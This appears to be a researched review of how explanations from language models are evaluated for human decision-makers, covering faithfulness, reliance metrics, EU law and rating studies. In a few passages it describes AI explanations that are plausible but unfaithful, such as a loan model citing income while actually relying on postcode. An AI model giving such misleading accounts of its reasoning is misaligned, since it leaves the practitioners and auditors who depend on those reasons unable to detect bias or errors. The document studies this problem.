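# Evaluating language-model explanations for human decision-makers

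## What is being evaluated, and the five standards

Language models now advise doctors, recruiters, loan officers, analysts and other professionals who make decisions. The advice usually consists of a recommendation and an explanation, which is the text that gives reasons for the recommendation. A language model may explain its own recommendation or one from a different model. The person who makes the decision, called the practitioner, may accept or reject the advice. Researchers evaluate explanations to see whether they improve these decisions and whether they cause any harm.

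*LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) describes a doctor who sees a prediction that a patient will probably develop hypertension within five years. The accompanying text mentions the patient's high cholesterol, family history of hypertension, age and weight, and adds that blood pressure is normal today but that these factors give cause for concern. Bilal and colleagues write that this narrative helps the doctor understand the reasoning behind the prediction. It may, but the doctor can't tell from reading it whether the prediction is right, whether those factors really produced it, or whether she will treat the patient any better for having read it.

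Older systems offered numbers or pictures instead. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and highlights part of the scan. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist has no answer. A language model would have given an answer, though not necessarily a correct one.

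Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of postal code sorting. People accept such a system because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has validated it. They argue that explanations matter when people can't write down everything they want from a system. A bank, for instance, can't specify in advance every form of discrimination it wants to avoid, so somebody has to read the system's reasons and judge whether they are sound. This works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision and the reader can judge them.

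### Kinds of explanation

A language model can write a justification after it has given its answer. It generates this justification from the case and the answer, much as a colleague could write a respectable defence of somebody else's decision. Nothing in the procedure makes the justification match the computation that produced the answer.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The model uses the trace as input when it produces the answer, so the trace can influence the result, which a later justification can't. Bilal and colleagues therefore class step-by-step reasoning as built-in interpretability. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, are more cautious and consider it unclear whether the reasoning that users see matches the output. Their caution seems right, because a trace can influence an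 answer without including everything else that influenced it. Many products also show only a summary of the trace, which can omit or simplify some of the steps.

In the hypertension paragraph, one model makes the prediction, a second method calculates how much each input contributed, and a language model turns those numbers into prose, so the paragraph belongs to neither kind. The numbers are called feature attributions, and the most common way to get them is SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, then adds this patient's details one at a time and measures how much the prediction changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order (age may matter more once cholesterol has been added), so SHAP averages over all possible orders, or in practice approximates that average. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the average prediction and this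 patient's. If the average risk is 20% and this patient's is 45%, SHAP might attribute 10 points to cholesterol, 8 to family history, 5 to age, 4 to weight and −2 to normal blood pressure, which add up to the 25-point difference.

An explanation based on SHAP attributions can be wrong because the language model misstates the numbers or because the numbers poorly reflect how the predicting model works. Bilal and colleagues warn that a slight change in the input can alter such attributions considerably even when the prediction stays the same.

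### Five standards and their usual substitutes

People ask five things of these explanations. Each is hard to measure directly, and studies often measure something easier.

| Standard | What would count as success | What studies often measure instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | Practitioners decide better, or as well in less time, because of the explanation | Ratings of how clear, relevant and complete the text is |
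| Transparency | The explanation accurately describes what determined the output, and readers understand it | Whether readers find the text convincing or feel that they understand |
| Trust | Practitioners' trust rises and falls with how often the AI is right, and they act accordingly | Average trust on a questionnaire |
| Fairness | Final decisions, or the errors in them, fall equally on different groups | Whether the model's output changes with a name, or whether people feel fairly treated |
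| Harm avoidance | Wrong or dangerous advice does not end in harm to anyone | How many explanations contain errors or unsafe statements |

**Text quality and usefulness.** Relevance, clarity and completeness are qualities of the text, so anyone can assess them by reading the explanation. Usefulness is the change an explanation makes to a decision, which has to be measured by comparison. If doctors given a recommendation and an explanation do better than doctors given no help, the recommendation alone may account for the difference. A fair test gives the comparison group the same recommendation without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose also using as a baseline how much explanations written by people help others with the same task.

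High text quality can even make an explanation less useful. A clear, complete defence of a wrong diagnosis may make the doctor more likely to accept it. A clumsy sentence may save the patient if it mentions a lab value the doctor overlooked.

**Plausibility and faithfulness.** *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) defines plausibility as how reasonable or convincing an explanation appears to a person, and faithfulness as whether it represents what led to the output. It adds truthfulness, which is agreement with the source material or with outside facts. An explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a loan model rejects an applicant largely because of her postcode, but the explanation cites her income and debts. The explanation is truthful because the figures are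 correct, and plausible because a loan officer would have cited the same things. It is still unfaithful, and an officer who checks it carefully will find nothing wrong. Tests of models' behaviour have often found such explanations.

Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI holds that an explanation is an argument for why a conclusion is valid, and that it need not be faithful to what the model did. His view appears in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar. He would judge an explanation by whether its facts are correct, its reasoning is accurate, the user can follow it, and it helps the user predict the system's other answers. This is a reasonable position for a doctor who has the time and knowledge to check every step, because a sound argument supports the treatment wherever it came from. It is much weaker for a practitioner who can't check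 the steps, and it fails for an auditor who needs to know whether the model used the postcode. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also distinguish between readers, saying that doctors need a clear rationale and some indication of uncertainty, auditors need records and reproducible justifications, and patients need plain language.

Even a faithful explanation achieves little if readers misunderstand it. Stumpf and colleagues separate perceived understanding, which people report on a questionnaire, from actual understanding, which researchers have to test. A reader who is confident in a mistaken understanding may use the system where it fails.

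**Trust and reliance.** Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. Because that definition is close to describing behaviour, it helps to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, while reliance is whether people follow the system's advice. A tired clinician may say she distrusts the system and still accept every recommendation it makes during a night shift.

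An explanation can increase trust without improving decisions. If the AI is wrong in one case out of five and an explanation makes practitioners agree with it more often whether it is right or wrong, they will accept more wrong advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, and researchers have several formulas for it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the AI is right. Expertise guarantees neither appropriate reliance nor calibrated trust. Ankolekar cites a study of mammogram reading in which incorrect AI suggestions pulled radiologists of every experience level towards the wrong diagnosis.

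**Fairness and harm.** Both standards concern people who may never see the explanation. Distributive fairness is about the decisions and the errors in them. A name-swap audit, which changes only a person's name or stated group and compares the outputs, can show that a model treats two otherwise identical job applicants differently. But the recruiter makes the decision, and may correct the difference or enlarge it. Asking applicants how they feel is no substitute for examining the decisions, since polite reasons can leave someone satisfied with a biased decision.

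Harm also depends on what happens after the model produces its text. An unsafe statement does no damage if the practitioner spots it, so it is worth separately measuring error recovery, which means reaching the correct decision even though the AI's advice was wrong. Rare dangers are the hardest to study. If advice is dangerous once in a thousand cases, a trial with 200 cases has about an 82% chance of containing no dangerous case.

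### What the law requires

European Union law gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but does not settle which of these standards the explanation must meet. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, in the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers significant adverse decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of its ruling on a phone contract, a company must describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand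 and challenge the result, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. This comes close to requiring faithfulness as well as clarity, but provides no test for either. Ankolekar finds no definition of a meaningful explanation in either law, and BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls for official guidelines. The GDPR's rules also cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a doctor's involvement can weaken a patient's claim, as Ankolekar observes. This gap is narrower for credit scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, cites a 2023 ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

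The GDPR duties apply now. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed most of its rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Council of the European Union, 2026). The delay covers the duties closest to the practitioner, which are human oversight and making a system's output interpretable to the organisation that uses it. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so on a plain reading it already applies. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are postponed, so its practical effect before December 2027 is unsettled.

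### Three levels of evaluation

Without a legal test, researchers have had to decide what counts as evidence. Much of their vocabulary comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who classified evaluations by who takes part and what tasks they do.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on a real task. To test a diagnostic aid, doctors diagnose patients with it. To test a system that gives homework hints, researchers look at students' results afterwards. Experts working on a shortened version of the task also count.
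- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people, who are often members of the public, and simplifies the task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change for the output to change.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal property stands in for quality, for example how few inputs an explanation uses.

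Evaluations lower on this list cost less but give less direct evidence. Only application-grounded studies measure usefulness in the setting where the explanations will be used. Asking people to predict the model's output is a fair test of whether they understand it, whereas asking them to pick the better of two explanations mostly measures plausibility. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered evaluation without people most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model under study, but they also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They wanted the levels to inform one another, so that researchers would learn which formal properties predict success on which real tasks.

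*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, found that application-grounded evaluation is rare because it takes so long and each study fits only one application. Four years later, Stumpf and colleagues still reported that many studies of explanations never involve people. At the same seminar, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth described a review of 160 publications that found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explanations. Papers also differ in how they use the names of the three levels. The 2021 survey uses "functionally-grounded" to mean faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects the model, while Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for any formal stand-in for quality. A good functionally-grounded score can therefore mean different things in two papers.

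The 2017 scheme does not include a newer method, the LLM judge, which uses a language model to grade explanations or take the place of a human participant. Its output can look like a human rating, but no person takes part, so it belongs with the functionally-grounded methods. It needs the same validation against people before its scores can replace human ratings.

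## How reliance and calibrated trust are calculated

To find out whether an explanation misled a practitioner, a researcher needs to know what the AI recommended, what the practitioner decided and what the right answer was. It also helps to know what the practitioner would have decided alone, but not every experiment records that.

### Deciding once or twice

In a two-step experiment, people decide a case unaided, see the AI's recommendation, and then make a final decision. Psychologists who study advice between people call this a judge-advisor system. In a one-step experiment, people see the case and the recommendation together and decide once. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used the two-step design and four used the one-step design, with two using both.

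Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue for recording a person's decision both before and after they see the AI's advice. Suppose a doctor and an AI both report no fracture on an X-ray that shows one. If the doctor answers only after seeing the advice, researchers know that she accepted wrong advice, but not whether she missed the fracture herself or saw it and deferred to the AI. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important, and researchers need her initial answer to detect it.

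Experiments that ask people to decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards may make them look more resistant to advice than they are at work. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the advice arrives, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. In one experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, either with the AI's recommendation in view from the start or after a first guess of their own. The experimenters found no clear difference in accuracy. However, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the best achievable scores differed between the two groups, so the similar accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that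 guessing first has no effect.

The one-step design can still fairly test whether an explanation is useful, as long as researchers randomly assign who sees the explanation along with the recommendation. But it doesn't show whose minds the explanation changed, or in which direction.

### The formulas, with an example

Suppose a doctor checks 100 X-rays for fractures, answering yes or no each time. At first she and the AI are both right in 58 cases, only she is right in 12, only the AI is right in 22, and neither is right in 8. Alone she would score 70% and the AI 80%. They disagree in 34 cases. Assume she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

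Without an explanation, a decision-maker switches to the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer in 9 of the 12 where only she is right. With an explanation, she switches in 18 of the 22 and keeps her own answer in 4 of the 12.

| Measure | Formula | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 78/100 = 78% | 80/100 = 80% |
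| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 80/100 = 80% | 92/100 = 92% |
| Switch rate | changes to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 14/34 = 41% | 26/34 = 76% |
| Overreliance | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Underreliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 11/80 = 14% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Error recovery | right final decisions after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 9/20 = 45% | 4/20 = 20% |
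| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 11/22 = 50% | 18/22 = 82% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 9/12 = 75% | 4/12 = 33% |
| False trust | wrong advice accepted ÷ all advice accepted | 11/80 = 14% | 16/92 = 17% |

RAIR and RSR come from Schemmer and colleagues. Calculating them requires the person's first answer, as does calculating the switch rate, so a one-step experiment can produce every measure in the table except these three.

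In yes-or-no tasks, error recovery is 100% minus overreliance. This doesn't hold when there are more than two possible answers, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis but chooses another wrong one has avoided overreliance without recovering from the error.

RAIR and RSR leave out the 66 cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI is relying on it or on herself. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overestimate their own competence, restricts its measures of appropriate reliance in the same way. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the measures miss mistakes that the doctor and the AI share. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that people's own biases may compound the errors of a biased AI. If a doctor and an AI overlook the same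 kind of fracture and the explanation makes her surer of the mistake, neither RAIR nor RSR changes.

The exclusion also shrinks the sample, so RSR in the example is calculated from only 12 of the 100 cases. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant 16 cases, eight of them with wrong advice, and participants were right on their own a little more than half the time. Each person's RSR was therefore calculated from only four or five decisions.

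Researchers use overreliance for different fractions, so anyone comparing published figures has to check the denominators. For the same decisions made without an explanation, the doctor's overreliance is 55% if the denominator is all cases with wrong advice, and 25% (100% minus RSR) if it is only those where she was right at first. Raees and Papangelis give a formula in their appendix that divides right answers changed to wrong ones by all initial disagreements, which makes it 3/34, or 9%.

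When the decision is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction inverted.) If a loan officer first estimates the risk of default at 10%, the AI's estimate is 30%, and her final estimate is 25%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. Like the agreement and switch rates, it measures how far people follow the AI, so a high value can be good or bad depending on whether the AI was right.

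### Higher accuracy from mere deference

Final accuracy in the example is the share of cases where both were right, plus RAIR times the share where only the AI was right, plus RSR times the share where only the doctor was right. The explanation raises accuracy from 78% to 80%, which looks like a small success.

But the doctor was worse at telling right advice from wrong when she had the explanation. Without it, she switched in 50% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 25% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 25 points. With it, she switched in 82% and 67%, a gap of 15 points. We can also compare her accuracy with what she would have averaged by switching equally often but at random. That average is 74.1% for the 14 switches she made without the explanation and 77.6% for the 26 she made with it, so her own judgement added 3.9 points without the explanation and 2.4 with it. Her accuracy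 rose to 80%, the same as the AI's own accuracy, because she deferred more often to an AI that was better than she was.

Suppose the doctor instead uses a worse AI, one that is right in 60 of the 100 cases. Both are right in 44, only she is right in 26, only the AI is right in 16, and neither is right in 14. If she switches to the AI's answer or keeps her own at the same rates as before, her accuracy is 71.5% without an explanation and about 65.8% with one, which is below the 70% she scores alone. At these rates, the explanation helps only if there are more than about 1.3 cases where only the AI is right for every case where only the doctor is right.

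Schoeffer and colleagues point out that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more advice, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge it. The rates at which people follow advice won't carry over perfectly from one AI to another, since people notice mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. Still, an experiment's result depends on how often its AI is right, which the experimenter usually chooses.

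In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their classifier classified 86% of reviews correctly, but they picked reviews on which it was right only half the time, so that participants would often get wrong advice. Highlighting the words that had influenced the classifier raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%. They conclude that people were not just relying on the AI more, because that would have lowered RSR significantly. This conclusion is too strong, since their reported statistics are compatible with anything from a ten-point fall in RSR to a five-point rise.

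Other experiments have found the trade-off more clearly. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The size of the drop in RSR is very uncertain, with an estimated range of 1 to 25%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The experimenters caution against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because they detected no difference between the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice and their effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

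### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the definitions of appropriate reliance into three views. The table shows how each view classifies the eight possible sequences, and how many of the doctor's cases with the better AI followed each sequence.

| First answer, advice, final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases without / with explanation |
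| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 / 8 |
| wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 / 0 |
| wrong, right, wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 11 / 4 |
| wrong, right, right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 11 / 18 |
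| right, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3 / 8 |
| right, wrong, right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 / 4 |
| right, right, wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 / 0 |
| right, right, right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 58 / 58 |

The traditional view measures only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, regardless of their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view counts only the cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten used the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view, and two used the dominance view, which measures whether the AI's influence on people does good or harm. The dominance view's term "beneficial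 over-reliance" can be confusing because it describes a good outcome, in which the doctor gave up a wrong answer for a right one.

Whether to count the eight cases that both the doctor and the AI got wrong depends on the question. A hospital should include them if it wants to know how many patients go home with an untreated fracture, but a researcher studying whether an explanation led doctors to abandon right answers should exclude them.

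Schemmer and colleagues also set a threshold for appropriate reliance. The person with the AI must do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. By this standard the doctor fails with the better AI, with or without explanations, because she never scores above the 80% it gets alone. With the worse AI and no explanation she passes, since her 71.5% beats both the 70% she gets alone and the AI's 60%. Yet her RAIR and RSR are the same as in the 78% case that failed, so whether her reliance counts as appropriate depends as much on which AI she has as on how she treats its advice.

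A deeper objection to all of these definitions is that they depend on the outcomes of decisions. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice was "appropriate" once and "inappropriate" once, although the loan officer could not have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI that is expected to do better than she would. They also show that people can rely on an AI perfectly and still make poor decisions. Suppose an AI labels only 10% of images correctly, and two people can always tell when it is right. Alone, one of them labels 80% of images correctly and the other 50%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, and their accuracy rises to 82% and 55%.

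### False trust and calibrated confidence

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge whether a language model's answers to exam problems were correct. They defined false trust as the share of the answers judged correct that were wrong. This equals 1 minus precision, the share of the answers judged correct that were correct.

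False trust is the chance that accepted advice is wrong, so a patient or a borrower would care about it. It is a weaker measure of the person's judgement because it also depends on how often the AI is right. When the AI is right in 80 cases, the doctor's false trust is 14% without explanations and 17% with them. When the AI is right in 60, the same behaviour gives 28% and 35%. A person can also keep false trust low by accepting almost no advice, so it should be reported with the share of right answers that people accept. In the example with the better AI, explanations raise that share from 69/80 (86%) to 76/80 (95%).

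Trust, unlike the choice to accept or reject advice, comes in degrees. To measure its calibration, researchers ask people how likely the AI is to be right, then compare those probabilities with how often it is right. Suppose the doctor says 95% for 50 of the X-rays, and the AI is right about 45 of them, or 90%. For the other 50 she says 85%, and the AI is right about 35, or 70%. The gaps are 5 and 15 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the cases gives an average calibration error of 10 points. The same calculation works for people's confidence in their own final decisions, but not for ratings on a scale from one to seven, because those aren't probabilities.

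Well-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good decisions either. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor puts its chance of being right at 80% for every X-ray, her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which advice to reject. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people the AI's confidence calibrated their trust without improving their decisions.

The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. If the AI is right 80% of the time overall, a doctor who says 80% for every case scores 0.16. A doctor who can distinguish the half of cases where the AI is right 95% of the time from the half where it is right 65% of the time, and who reports those probabilities, scores about 0.14. The Brier score is a proper scoring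 rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) shows that any scheme of payoffs for decisions has an equivalent proper scoring rule for beliefs, so researchers can study decisions and beliefs on the same scale.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

These measures don't show why some explanations help people spot wrong advice and most don't. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the recommendation.

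Their main example is a maze. An AI says whether there is a way through, and a person has to accept or reject the answer. If the AI gives only its answer, she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws a path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. This resembles a well-known class of problems in computer science, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The check can only confirm that there is a way through, since a bad path doesn't rule out a good one.

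Small changes to the task can remove the benefit. Fok and Weld predict that if the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest and draws only the path to its choice, the drawing won't help, because the reader still doesn't know how far away the other two are. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help.

Most explanations in the research literature tell the reader what influenced the AI without showing that its answer is right. In Fok and Weld's example, highlighted words in a film review may show that the AI noticed the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer thought the film was terrible. Fok and Weld want explanations to help the reader check the answer, so they hold, like Peter Clark, that the explanation of a single decision need not be faithful.

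The paper supports the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't let the person verify the AI's recommendation, and the two together did no better than the better of them alone. In five, the explanation did let the person verify it, and the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three, the team beat both without a verifiable explanation, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score.

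That pattern is impressive but less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the studies' results. The five successes also came from tasks with definite answers, such as mazes and trivia, and people may work well with AI on such tasks for other reasons. Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard, so an explanation could fail to meet it and still be useful to a practitioner who has to make the decision anyway.

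If the theory is even roughly right, explanations will be of limited help in lending and recruitment. A loan officer can check the income given in an explanation, but no explanation lets her verify today whether the borrower will repay, because that depends partly on future events. Medicine falls in between, because a doctor can look for a fracture line at the spot described in an explanation but can't check a five-year prognosis.

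Explanations also seem able to help without verifying anything. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI diagnoses lung cancer and its explanation highlights a mark outside the lung. The doctor still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer, but she knows not to rely on this diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such obvious mistakes are rare. Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't check the exam answers either, but they were somewhat better at judging them when the explanation argued both for and against the answer.

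### Comparison with an ideal user

A score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing the best score possible. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore compare people with a hypothetical ideal user who sees the same case, the same advice and the person's own first answer. The ideal user knows how often the advice and the first answer tend to be right in such cases, and always chooses the one more likely to be right. This also answers Fok and Weld's objection about the two identical loans, because the ideal user treats them alike and is not faulted for the default.

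The method uses four scores. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person. The benchmark is the score an ideal user would achieve. The third is the person's actual score. The fourth is what an ideal user would score if they had to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the person did, but could choose the best cases in which to do it. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus the fourth score, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the fourth score minus the actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to show how much of the possible gain people missed.

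In the example with the better AI, the baseline is 80%. If the X-rays contain enough information for the ideal user to settle every disagreement correctly, she scores 58 + 22 + 12 = 92%. This is an upper limit, since real images may be ambiguous.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 92% | 92% |
| Best score with the doctor's number of switches | 84% | 88% |
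| Doctor's actual score | 78% | 80% |
| Reliance loss | 8 points | 4 points |
| Discrimination loss | 6 points | 8 points |

The ideal user would switch in 22 of the 34 disagreements. The doctor switches 14 times without the explanation, which is 8 too few, and 26 times with it, which is 4 too many. The explanation therefore brings her closer to the right amount of reliance, but it also makes her worse at choosing which cases to switch in. The net effect is a two-point gain in accuracy.

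Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the method to published experiments and in two cases changed what the results seem to mean. The first experiment used the same kind of hotel reviews as Schemmer and colleagues. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little from consulting the participants, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, whatever the explanations were like. The second used questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. They did, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so lowering people's trust in the AI would have addressed the smaller problem.

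Guo, Ustun and Hullman extend the approach to explanations and begin with a surprising result. The ideal user gains nothing from an explanation. The AI produces its explanation from the case and its own recommendation, and the ideal user already has both and draws every possible conclusion from them. Any benefit to real people must therefore come from their limits, for example because they overlooked a detail or didn't know what it implied. This isn't an argument against explanations, since every doctor has such limits. It does mean that an explanation can at best help her use information that was already there. (If the AI has seen test results that she can't see, the result no longer holds, and an explanation may tell her something new.)

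They then define three values that a researcher can estimate in turn:

- The theoretic value is how much better the ideal user does with the details of each case than with only the overall frequencies. If it is small, no explanation can help much.
- The human-complementary value is how much of that information people's unaided decisions have not already captured.
- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual scores when they get the explanation, which is usefulness in the sense of a fair experiment.

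They illustrate the theoretic value with the decision whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that an ideal user who looked at each case would score about 0.12 more than one who treated all patients alike, an improvement of roughly a quarter. There is therefore room for explanations to improve this decision.

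The other two values help explain why explanations succeed in one experiment and fail in another. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, no type of explanation changed their accuracy by more than two points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman find that the explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and that a small pilot without explanations could have shown this in advance. With the hotel reviews, which people judged poorly on their own, highlighting the influential words raised accuracy by 10 points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights are a placebic explanation, one that looks like an explanation but carries no relevant information. The most likely interpretation is that any highlighting made people defer more to the AI, which raised their accuracy because the AI was much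 better at the task than they were.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that their framework refutes the verifiability theory. They argue that an explanation that doesn't reveal the right answer can still help if it prompts people to make better use of what they know, for example by indicating that the AI is unreliable in this case. They are right in principle, and the mark outside the lung is an example. But neither of their two reanalyses contains an explanation that people couldn't verify and that made them more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. Until experiments produce more such cases, verifiability remains the better practical guide to which explanations will help, even if it doesn't always hold.

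The ideal-user method requires researchers to know the right answers and put a value on every outcome. They also need enough data to estimate what the ideal user would do, because with few cases and long texts the estimate can be spuriously perfect. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), Chu and Huang study language models that rely on imperfect partners. They avoid this last problem by inventing scenarios whose probabilities and costs are all known, but real practitioners don't work in such scenarios.

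Every formula here is harder to apply to language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that their output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, a treatment plan may name the right drug but the wrong dose, and a doctor may accept the drug and correct the dose. RAIR and RSR have no category for this case. A payoff scale can give the plan partial credit, but someone has to decide how much the right drug at the wrong dose is worth.

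## Ratings and questionnaires filled in by people

Ratings are very common because they are easy to collect. A researcher shows someone an explanation and asks for a score. Unlike measures of reliance, ratings do not require a right answer or a record of what people decided.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people judged language models' medical answers. Most had 20 raters or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support had the fewest, with a median of two, possibly because qualified clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit. Only 29% of the 142 studies reported that raters didn't know whether a person or a model had written the answer, and 56% gave no information about this.

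Hiding which model wrote an answer can also change what people rate. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, five specialists in bone stress injuries rated anonymised answers from five models. The researchers removed the reference lists so that the raters could not use them to identify a model. This made the comparison fairer, but a doctor at work could have checked the references.

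### What the forms ask

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues distinguish between the goodness of an explanation, which independent researchers judge from the text, and satisfaction, which is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it. Their satisfaction scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The table compares some of these statements with wording that Tam and colleagues collected from clinical studies.

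| Quality | Clinical studies | Hoffman and colleagues' scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The answer meets the standard of information that hospital staff give | The explanation is useful to my goals |
| Clarity | The reasoning is "clear, straightforward, and understandable" | From the explanation, I understand how the tool works |
| Completeness | The answer presents all the additional examinations | The explanation has sufficient detail, and seems complete |
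| Satisfaction | A single score from 1 (dissatisfied) to 10 (very satisfied) | The explanation is satisfying |
| Trust | Medical sources verify all of the information | The explanation lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to |

The clinical wording is mostly about the text, while Hoffman and colleagues' wording is about the reader. The difference is largest for trust. A doctor who confirms that medical sources support an answer has rated the answer's accuracy, but she may still not trust the AI.

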